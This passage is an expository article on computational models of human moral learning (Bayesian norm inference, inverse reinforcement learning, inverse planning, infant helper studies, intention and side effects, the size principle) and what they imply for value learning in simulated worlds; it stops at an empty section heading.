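# Computational models of human moral learning and what they imply for value learning in simulated environments

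## The problem of learning values from behaviour

Value learning means using people's behaviour, judgments or feedback to infer what they want or believe is right, so that an artificial agent can act on it. People make similar inferences about one another from early childhood. Cognitive scientists often model this ability as Bayesian inference, in which a learner considers several explanations and updates its confidence in each as evidence comes in. Computer scientists have built artificial learners on the same principle, mostly in small simulated worlds, and researchers disagree about how well these learners would work in larger ones.

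A newcomer to a village sees a woman walk around an orchard, although the direct path to the well runs through it. She may prefer the longer path, the village may have a rule against crossing the orchard, or she may have been deep in conversation and missed the gap in the hedge. The newcomer has to choose among these explanations, because only a rule would also give them a reason to stay out.

The woman's values are what she wants or holds to be right, such as a quiet walk or healthy trees. A norm is a shared rule that classifies behaviour as allowed, forbidden or required in a group. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) distinguishes legal norms such as traffic laws, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness, and notes that some exist as text while others emerge from repeated interaction. If the orchard rule is unwritten, the newcomer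 has little besides behaviour to learn it from. An intention is the set of outcomes an agent acts to bring about, as opposed to the side effects it foresees. If the woman goes round to spare the roots, knowing that this will make her late, sparing the roots is her intention and lateness is a side effect. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* treats this distinction as essential to moral judgment.

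Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, objects to treating norms as rules because it is unclear what a rule is when nobody has written or spoken it. She instead defines normativity by what people do, namely complying, enforcing and commenting. Her objection is also relevant to artificial learners, because a designer who writes candidate norms as sentences in a formal language has already decided what kind of thing the learner can find.

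### Rewards and policies

Computer scientists usually describe the walker's situation as a Markov decision process, whose parts Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. A state is a situation the agent can be in, here a square on the village map. An action is something the agent can do there, such as a step north. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and represents what the agent wants. A policy π says which action to take in every state. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the total reward the agent can expect from following it:

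V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state.

Suppose the woman receives a reward of −1 for each step, without discounting, and that the path through the orchard takes 4 steps while the path around it takes 7. If nothing else matters, the optimal policy is to go through. Now add a penalty p for entering the orchard. Going through is then worth −(4 + p) and going around is worth −7, so going around is optimal when p is greater than 3. A newcomer who sees her go around and assumes she plans well can conclude only that p is greater than 3, because penalties of 4 and 400 would produce the same walk.

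The penalty may reflect her own taste or a village rule, and a single reward function does not separate the two. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) separates them explicitly. Each agent has a reward function for its individual desires, while a norm is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. An agent that cares about norms subtracts an expected penalty for violation from its reward. The separation is useful because desires differ between people, whereas the norm applies to everyone in the group.

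### Bayes' rule

The newcomer's three explanations form a hypothesis space, the set of candidates that the learner is able to consider. The prior P(h) is the probability the learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the evidence. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of the observed evidence d if h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of h once the evidence is in:

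P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all hypotheses in the space and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the newcomer considers three explanations for a villager taking the long path, with prior probabilities of 0.2 for a rule, 0.3 for a personal preference and 0.5 for accident. A villager who obeys a rule or prefers the long path takes it 80% of the time, and a villager with no reason either way takes it 40% of the time. After one detour, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives the posteriors.

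| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of her detour | Posterior after one detour | Posterior after five detours by five people | Posterior after five detours by the same woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Her preference | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Accident | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

One detour does little to distinguish between accident, preference and rule. Five detours by five people are strong evidence of a rule, because one woman's taste does not explain why her neighbours walk the same way. Five detours by the same woman eliminate accident, but the odds of preference to rule stay at their prior value of 3 to 2, and five hundred more would not change them. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited evidence of that kind would not single out one hypothesis. The newcomer needs another kind of evidence,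 such as the routes other people take, or a villager scolding a child who climbs through the hedge.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Children face the newcomer's problem on a larger scale, and researchers have long disagreed about how they solve it. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus began in linguistics. A child who hears "The boy will win" turned into "Will the boy win?" could conclude that English speakers form questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. As *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* explains, that rule would turn "The boy who can swim will win" into the ungrammatical "Can the boy who swim will win?" Linguists who make the argument hold that children come to know the correct rule without hearing enough evidence for it, so they must be born with part of the knowledge.

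Moral learning poses the same problem. Children judge cases they have never met, and their experience fits many different sets of principles, so something in the mind must favour some sets over others. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) points out that young children rarely get explicit instruction in abstract moral principles or how to weigh them. They mostly see particular decisions, rewards and punishments, which reflect adults' principles indirectly and with noise. Yet *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that by the age of three or four, children typically say that hitting would be wrong in a place with no rule against it, even if adults there had given permission.

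Explicit instruction would not close the gap either, since any finite list of rules leaves cases open. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm where mice follow two rules. Some participants read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, others that mice must not visit them. All then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 after permissions and 5.74 after prohibitions. Neither answer follows logically from the rules. Participants seem to have assumed that a teacher who lists permissions has listed all of them, and likewise for prohibitions. Young children do not fully share this pattern. In *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, children who learned prohibitions stayed restrictive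 about new cases until age five.

Researchers disagree about what the learner starts with. Defenders of a universal moral grammar, whose position *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* summarises, hold that children have innate representations for parsing actions, intentions and harms. The philosopher Shaun Nichols denies that children have too little evidence to learn moral rules. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols argues that children hear plenty of talk about what counts as a violation and infer the rules from it by ordinary statistical inference. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality* likewise stresses how much experience of helping and harming children have from early in life, but presents morality as something children construct, neither innate nor simply learned. May is sympathetic to Nichols but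 notes that parents seldom spell out the exceptions to a rule, and that adults sometimes revise their morals after noticing an inconsistency, which looks unlike learning rules from examples.

In Bayesian terms, all sides need a learner with a hypothesis space and a prior, but they disagree about where these come from and how specific they are to morality. Nichols's statistical learner must be able to represent the candidate rules before it can compare them, so plentiful data weaken the case for innate moral rules but do not remove the need for structure in the learner. A child gets that structure from evolution, culture or earlier learning, while an artificial learner gets it from its designer or training data.

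### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy or a record of behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), partly in the hope of modelling human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

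Many reward functions are always consistent with the observed behaviour. One assigns zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. In the detour example, any penalty above 3 also explains the behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers put a prior over reward functions and updated it with Bayes' rule, assuming that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. Cognitive scientists call the similar inferences people make about one another inverse planning.

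Much of the early success depended on information that designers supplied. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights were unknown. They proved that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, but acknowledged that it may never recover that function. That guarantee is enough for teaching a skill, but less reassuring if the goal is to learn what the expert values.

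### Toy worlds

Most experiments on value learning take place in a toy world, a simulated environment with few states and actions and a short list of candidate goals or norms written by its designer. It is typically a grid with some objects and one or more simulated agents that pursue goals or follow norms while a learner watches. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world, agents gather apples, a river slowly fills with dirt, and coloured regions mark each agent's territory. One possible norm forbids stepping onto another agent's land where apples grow. The researchers generated 68 candidate norms by combining a small vocabulary of conditions and numerical thresholds, and the learner infers which of these norms are in force.

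Researchers have good reasons to use toy worlds. The most direct measure of error in IRL compares the learned policy with the expert's under the true reward function, and as Arora and Doshi note, that requires knowing the true reward. The designer of a toy world knows it because they wrote it, but nobody knows it for a real person. Toy worlds also let researchers control exactly what the learner sees and compare its conclusions with those of people who watch the same scenes.

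However, a simple grid world gives the learner information that it would not have in a real setting. According to *IRL in General Environments*, typical algorithms assume a world with finitely many states and do not specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. In a grid world, the data already include the action "she stepped north", but with camera footage of a real orchard, someone must first decide which of the woman's movements count as actions and what else she could have done.

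### Four ways to fail at scale

Critics often say that value learning works in toy worlds but fails to scale. They could mean any of four problems, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

Learning values from behaviour can require too much computation. Most IRL methods solve a whole decision process for every reward function they try, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world, doubling with each added yes-or-no fact. The number of possible sets of norms also doubles with each candidate norm. With 68 candidates there are 2⁶⁸ sets, about 3 × 10²⁰, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had to approximate by updating each norm separately. The same growth long limited assistance games, in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start, to small problems. Researchers can test for this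 failure by enlarging the world, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring computing time and accuracy.

The true value may not be among the candidates the learner considers. Suppose the villagers avoid the orchard because of a wasps' nest, which the newcomer never considered. After seeing ten people each take a detour, the newcomer would use the numbers above to assign a probability of more than 0.99 to a rule that does not exist. More computing power would not correct this error. The appropriate test is to remove the true hypothesis from the list and check whether the learner detects that none of the others fits well.

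The learner also needs a model of how people choose, and Arora and Doshi describe the usual assumption that the observed agent follows an optimal policy. If the woman doesn't mind crossing but doesn't know about the gap in the hedge, a learner that assumes she knows the whole map will infer a penalty above 3 when the true penalty is 0. Repeated observation makes the error worse, because she will take the long way every day. Simulated walkers that plan exactly as the learner assumes cannot expose this problem, so the evidence has to come from real people or from simulated people who make realistic mistakes.

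Finally, a learned reward function may not carry over to a new environment, although Russell expected reward functions to transfer better than policies because a small change in the world can make a policy useless without changing what the agent wants. Suppose a flood lengthens the path around the orchard from 7 steps to 57. A walker with a penalty of 4 now crosses the orchard, while one with a penalty of 400 still goes around. A learner that inferred the wrong penalty would predict every walk correctly before the flood, so testing it on the original map could not reveal the error that makes it fail afterward.

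Some recent work already counts against a blanket verdict. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and an evolutionary search to improve them against expert demonstrations. The method recovered accurate rewards in simulated robot control, grid worlds with verbal instructions, and tasks on an Android phone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys another use of IRL outside grid worlds, in the post-training of language models. *GRACE* is evidence that the computation can scale further than early methods allowed, and that a designer need not list every candidate reward by hand. It is weaker evidence about the model of human choice, because its demonstrations came from experts at well-defined tasks, whereas people in everyday life are seldom experts and their tasks are seldom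 well defined.

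## Inferring goals and intentions by inverse planning

The orchard example used likelihoods of 80% and 40% without deriving them. Inverse planning derives such numbers from a model of how people plan. An observer who knows the map can work out which steps make sense for someone heading to the well and which for someone heading to the mill. After seeing a step, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each destination.

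### From a list of goals to a posterior

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork, and the observer assigns equal prior probability to two destinations, the well (goal A) and the mill (goal B). The well is 3 steps away by the left path and 5 by the right. The mill is 5 steps away by the left path and 3 by the right.

Next, the observer computes the value of each action under each goal. This value, Q_G(s, a), is the total reward the traveller can expect if she takes action a in state s and plans well for goal G from then on. If each step gives a reward of −1, going left has a value of −3 under goal A and going right has a value of −5. These values swap under goal B, so going left is worth 2 more than going right under A and 2 less under B.

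If the traveller always chose the best action, a single step would settle the matter. Real people hesitate and misjudge distances, so most models assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, G) = exp(β Q_G(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_G(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions available in state s. The parameter β sets how reliably the traveller picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never errs. The observer uses these probabilities as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The second step in the table is a left turn at another fork with the same differences in value.

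| β | Probability of going left if heading for the well | Probability of going left if heading for the mill | Posterior for the well after one step left | Posterior after two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both rows describe the same walk. After two steps, an observer who assumes the traveller is reliable is nearly certain that the goal is the well, while one who assumes the traveller is erratic has learned little. Each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the well by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 for the first observer (β = 1) and 1.2 for the second (β = 0.1). The second observer would need twenty steps to become as confident as the first is after two.

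The assumption can also mislead an observer. A traveller who wants the mill but whose true β is 0.1 will still go left 45% of the time. Whenever she does, an observer who assumes β = 1 becomes 88% confident that she wants the well. Choosing a better β would fix this error, but no value of β describes a traveller with a systematic bias, such as one who always underestimates uphill distances.

Another difficulty is that the formula contains only the product of β and the values. If all rewards double and β halves, every choice probability stays the same. A strong desire pursued carelessly therefore produces the same behaviour as a weak desire pursued carefully, so an observer needs separate evidence about β to infer how much something matters to a person.

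### Tests against human judgments

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this pattern. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. Three squares were marked A, B and C, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal.

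Participants took account of routes the alien could have used but did not. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap, they lowered their ratings for B, because an alien heading for B would have gone straight through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same walk did not lower their ratings for B. The inverse planning model produced the same pattern.

Baker and colleagues compared three inverse planning models and a simple rule of thumb. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings.

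| Model | Assumption about the alien | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Pursues one goal throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Changing goal | May switch goals after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal | May visit one other place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb | Wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model fits best, but the rule of thumb fits almost as well without using the whole path, so a high correlation is weak evidence that people invert a planner. The animations in which the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well provide better evidence. If the alien had earlier gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The changing-goal model predicted this difference, but the rule of thumb predicted nearly equal ratings.

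The best-fitting value of β, which sets how rational the alien is assumed to be, depended on the model's hypothesis space. The fixed-goal model fitted people's current-goal ratings best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. A model that cannot represent a change of mind has to treat every change of direction as random error, so it needs a lower β. A learner with too few candidate goals may likewise conclude that people are erratic when they are pursuing a goal it cannot represent.

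In these experiments the researchers supplied the three goals, the cost of each move, the planning model and the general form of the prior. They then chose β and the probability of switching goals to fit people's ratings. They also told participants that the aliens were heading for marked places. The results therefore tell us about how people choose between listed goals, but they don't explain how people think of possible goals when none are marked.

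The aliens could see the whole maze, so participants did not have to infer what an alien believed. In *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum removed this simplification. Participants watched a student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, one hidden behind a building, and three kinds of food truck that might park there. When the student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one, people infer that she was hoping for the Mexican truck, although it never appears. The model produces the same inference by evaluating combinations of preferences and beliefs, and it matched people's ratings better than simpler versions that left out false beliefs or the effort of walking. The researchers again listed the possibilities: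 three trucks, two spots and a set of initial beliefs about which truck was where.

### Helping and hindering

The goals so far have been places or lunches. Helping is harder to represent because it has no characteristic movement. One person helps by pushing, another by stepping aside, and a third by clearing a path. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), defined helping by its purpose instead. An agent j who cares about agent i receives this reward:

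R_j = ρ × (the reward j expects i to receive) − (the cost of j's own action)

Agent j is a helper that gains when i gains if ρ is positive, and a hinderer that gains when i loses if ρ is negative. The size of ρ represents how much j cares about i compared with its own effort, so ρ is a simple kind of welfare weight.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward by pushing a smaller agent towards its goal and 0.1 by staying put, and the push adds 2 to the smaller agent's expected reward. Pushing is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to a helper with ρ = 1, −1 to an indifferent agent and −3 to a hinderer with ρ = −1. With β = 2, their probabilities of pushing are 0.90, 0.14 and 0.003. After one push, an observer with equal priors would assign a probability of 0.86 to helping, 0.14 to indifference and almost nothing to hindering.

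Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of a large agent and a small one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the scenarios, move a boulder. At four points in each of 24 scenarios, participants chose whether the large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. The researchers also built a comparison model that predicted the answers from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, without any planning.

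Across all judgments, inverse planning correlated with people's answers at 0.83 and the visual cue model at 0.77. The cue model did slightly better for the flower and tree goals, but in telling helping from hindering it reached only 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. The cue model also transferred poorly. After Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgments of the boulder scenarios was only 0.42. Inverse planning defines helping by its purpose, so its definition still applies when the means of helping change.

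People's concept of helping is broader than the model's, though. In one video, the small agent is about to reach the flower when the large agent gives it a push and then walks off to the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not treat it that way because the small agent hardly needed it and the large one could have saved its effort. Agents in the model also never help with a hopeless task, whereas people often do.

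Here too, the designers supplied much of what the model used. They listed the four goals, gave them equal priors, set β to 2, chose ranges of reward strengths that fitted the videos well, and defined helping. The model inferred which goal was being pursued in each video.

An observer also needs to see situations that reveal an agent's intentions. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, used a version of the same model with a robot as the large agent and a cube of cheese as the small one. A simulated helpful robot that planned efficiently sometimes had nothing to do because the cheese had already reached its goal, so the model could not distinguish help from indifference. The researchers then searched for animations that would make the robot's attitude as clear as possible to an inverse planner. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely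 to identify the relationship between the characters from these animations than from ordinary efficient behaviour. A value learner usually has to work from ordinary behaviour, because people seldom act to show an observer their values.

### Do infants bring these expectations with them?

Adults have had years to learn what helping looks like, so if infants recognised it in their first year, that would suggest part of the model's structure develops early or is innate. Research on infants has to separate an expectation that agents pursue goals efficiently from a preference for agents who help. Baker and colleagues review studies of the expectation, which found that six-month-olds treat simple human movements as goal-directed and that infants between six and twelve months expect even moving shapes to take efficient routes.

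In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When an experimenter offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for infants' preference for the helper in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, and infants might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the climber's gaze drives the preference. If so, infants need to see what the climber is trying to do before they favour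 the helper, as an inverse planning account would predict.

Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice without success to reproduce a related experiment, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, retested the 2007 finding using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

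The largest test is ManyBabies 4, a replication of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results for 1,018 infants, 567 of whom were aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and met the criteria for analysis. In the social condition, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The report concludes that the effect is weaker than previously estimated, absent, or later to develop.

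Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, defend a broader version of the claim. They say meta-analyses still show an overall preference for prosocial characters when the failed replications are included. They also report new experiments with 141 infants over video calls, in which a puppet loses its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. Infants looked more at the consistent helper than at the consistent hinderer. This supports some early preference, but it does not show that the hill result holds, because Woo and colleagues tested older infants with a different story and measured looking instead of reaching.

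In their other experiments, some puppets acted the same way four times and the opposite way once. The evidence that infants preferred the more helpful puppet was mixed, and there was none when the odd action came first. An ideal observer might assume that kind puppets help 80% of the time and unkind ones 20%. After four helpful acts and one unhelpful act, it would put the odds that the puppet is kind at 64 to 1, whatever the order. If eleven-month-olds do evaluate characters, they do not yet seem to combine evidence in this way.

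These results don't undermine the adult experiments, because inverse planning can describe adult judgment however adults acquired it. They do weaken the argument that humans are born with a concept of helping. They provide little evidence about whether infants expect efficient action, since an infant could understand exactly what the helper was doing and still not prefer the helper.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

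Knowing someone's goal does not settle which outcomes they intended. In a standard moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In both cases the goal is to save five people and one person dies, yet many people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. A common explanation is that the death is a side effect in the first case and a means of saving the five in the second.

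In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg, Levine and Tenenbaum turned this explanation into a model. They represented each dilemma as an influence diagram, a graph that connects a decision to its consequences and the consequences to the agent's utility. They identified intentions by counterfactual contrast. Roughly, an outcome is intended if the agent would have chosen differently had the action not produced it.

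A simplified calculation illustrates the contrast. If each death has a value of −1, diverting the trolley is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If the diverted trolley would have missed the person on the side track, diverting would be worth 0 and the bystander would still do it, so the bystander did not intend that person's death. If diverting would not have saved the five, it would be worth −6 and the bystander would leave the switch alone, so the bystander did intend to save them.

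In the footbridge case, if the push had not put the man in the trolley's way, the five would have died anyway and there would have been no reason to push him, so his being in the way was part of the plan. Philosophers have long disputed whether someone who pushes him also intends his death, or only intends his body to stop the trolley. The model's answer depends on whether the diagram has one node for "the trolley hits him" or separate nodes for the impact and the death. Whoever draws the diagram makes that choice and so settles part of the moral question before inference begins.

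An observer who doesn't know the bystander's utilities must infer them first. Suppose the person on the side track is the bystander's rival, and the observer is unsure whether the bystander cares about all lives equally or would value the rival's death at +3. With five people on the main track and β = 3, either kind of bystander would almost certainly divert the trolley, so diverting it is no evidence of malice. If the main track were empty, a well-meaning bystander would divert the trolley about 5% of the time and a malicious one almost always, so diverting it would multiply the odds of malice by about 21.

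Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues used their model to explain people's judgments of intention and permissibility in classic trolley problems and new variants. They provided the causal structure, the possible utilities and the rule for deriving permissibility from intentions and consequences. The causal structure is easy to provide for a written dilemma, which includes the effects of each action. An artificial agent in an unfamiliar setting would have to learn the causal structure before it could tell a means from a side effect.

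### Plans that go wrong

A Boltzmann-rational traveller knows the value of every action but sometimes fails to choose the best one. People also make mistakes because they follow a sensible plan that doesn't look far enough ahead. In a maze of locked doors where each key opens one door and then disappears, someone who wants a blue gem behind two doors might use their only key on the first door and get stuck. Their goal is clear from their actions, even though they never reach it.

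Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search for such cases. Their simulated agent draws a random search budget, the maximum number of states it will consider. It searches for a route to its goal, favouring promising states but with some randomness. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found and plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. A small budget can lead it to backtrack or waste a key.

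The observer runs this model in reverse, using a collection of guesses. Each guess consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As each new observation arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. It extends any plan that has run out, and leaves the others as they are.
2. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted the observation well.
3. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it can discard weak ones, copy strong ones and propose new goals or plans close to what the agent has just done.

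The total weight of the guesses that share a goal approximates that goal's posterior probability. The observer saves computation by not working out the best action in every state for every goal.

In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths through the maze of doors and keys, six of which contained mistakes or ended in failure. The algorithm's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89. A Boltzmann-rational model correlated at only 0.51, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given it the paths in advance to simplify its calculations. When an agent turned back for a second key, people changed their minds about its goal, while the Boltzmann model tended to treat the reversal as a random error. With eight participants, this evidence is only suggestive, but the difference between the two models is large.

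The researchers then measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of a path. For this test, the Boltzmann model had no advance access to the paths.

| Task | Candidate goals | States | Correct: plan search | Correct: Boltzmann model | Seconds per step: plan search | Seconds per step: Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
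| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The Boltzmann model performed best in the smallest world and at chance in two of the others. Most of the difference arose because the researchers stopped its calculations in the larger worlds before they finished. The version of the model with advance access ranked the true goal first in 80%, 96% and 100% of cases in the last three tasks, more often than plan search did. The results therefore show that inverse planning can handle enormous numbers of states, but they are weaker evidence that the new model of human choice identifies goals more accurately.

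The test data also favoured plan search, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had generated the imperfect paths with the planner that the algorithm assumes. To check this, they tested the algorithm on paths from five people. In the maze, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases for people and 73% for simulated agents that matched its assumptions. In the block task, the figures were 73% and 87%. Accuracy fell to 43% when simulated agents in the block task estimated their distance from the goal much more crudely. The researchers attribute such drops partly to the agents' highly random behaviour, which would be hard for any method to interpret.

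Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers a goal and a series of partial plans. Its designers supply the list of goals, the equal priors, a symbolic description of the world's rules, the planner and the distribution of search budgets. The number of states ranges from 125 to about 10³⁰ across the four tasks, but no task has more than 20 listed goals.

### Reducing the number of samples

Sometimes an observer sees only a single moment, such as a person standing beside a key, and no actions. To infer the person's goal, the observer has to consider where the person might have come from as well as where they might be going. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and discarded those that did not pass through the observed position. On a 7-by-7 grid, it used more than 300,000 simulated journeys for each goal.

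*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) obtained comparable results with 10 samples. Its algorithm borrows from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. The algorithm starts at the observed position and simulates one path forwards to the goal and another backwards into the past, so every simulated journey passes through the observed position. When choosing earlier positions, it samples more often those from which the observed position would have been a likely next step, then corrects the weights so that this does not bias the estimate. A random stopping rule keeps the backward path from continuing forever.

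In one task, someone spelling a word with six lettered blocks has to leave before finishing, and the observer must guess the intended word and which blocks the person touched. The old method of simulating complete journeys sometimes produced no usable sample in 1,000 attempts. With 10 samples, the new method was still rough on this task, but far closer to the converged answer than the old one. Across mazes and blocks, the new method's inferences correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 participants. This makes it more plausible that people could make such inferences with little computation, but it does not prove that they use a similar method.

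The algorithm keeps the Boltzmann model of choice and the designer's list of goals. It evaluates every goal on that list, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals as well as paths, which would make long lists practical, but someone would still have to specify what belongs on them. More recent systems such as *GRACE* have a language model propose the candidate goals instead.

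## Learning the scope of a rule from a few violations

A newcomer who sees a villager scold a child for climbing through the orchard hedge learns that a rule exists, but not its scope. The rule may apply only to children, or to everyone. It may only forbid entering the orchard, or it may also require people to stop others who enter. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, note that the little moral instruction young children get usually consists of injunctions such as "don't!", which leave these questions open. Learners therefore have to infer a rule's scope from a few violations, usually without being told which people and actions it doesn't cover.

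### The size principle

Children face a similar problem with words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, and further examples of Dalmatians would never contradict the broader meanings. Yet in an experiment that Lopez (2018) describes in *Learning Moral Rules*, three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians extended it only to Dalmatians.

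The likelihood explains why. Suppose that examples come at random from the things the true hypothesis covers. If hypothesis h covers |h| things, each of them has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. For n independent examples, all covered by h, the likelihood is:

P(d | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

If h fails to cover even one example, its likelihood is 0. For two hypotheses that both fit, dividing one likelihood by the other gives the strength of the evidence for the narrow one:

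P(d | narrow) / P(d | wide) = (|wide| / |narrow|)ⁿ

This is the size principle. Each example favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and its advantage over broader ones grows exponentially with the number of examples. May illustrates this with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls. But a six-sided die produces any particular sequence with probability (1/6)¹² and a ten-sided die with probability (1/10)¹², so the rolls favour the six-sided die by about 460 to 1. The ten-sided die is less likely because much of its probability is on sixes, sevens and other numbers that never came up.

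### Acts and outcomes

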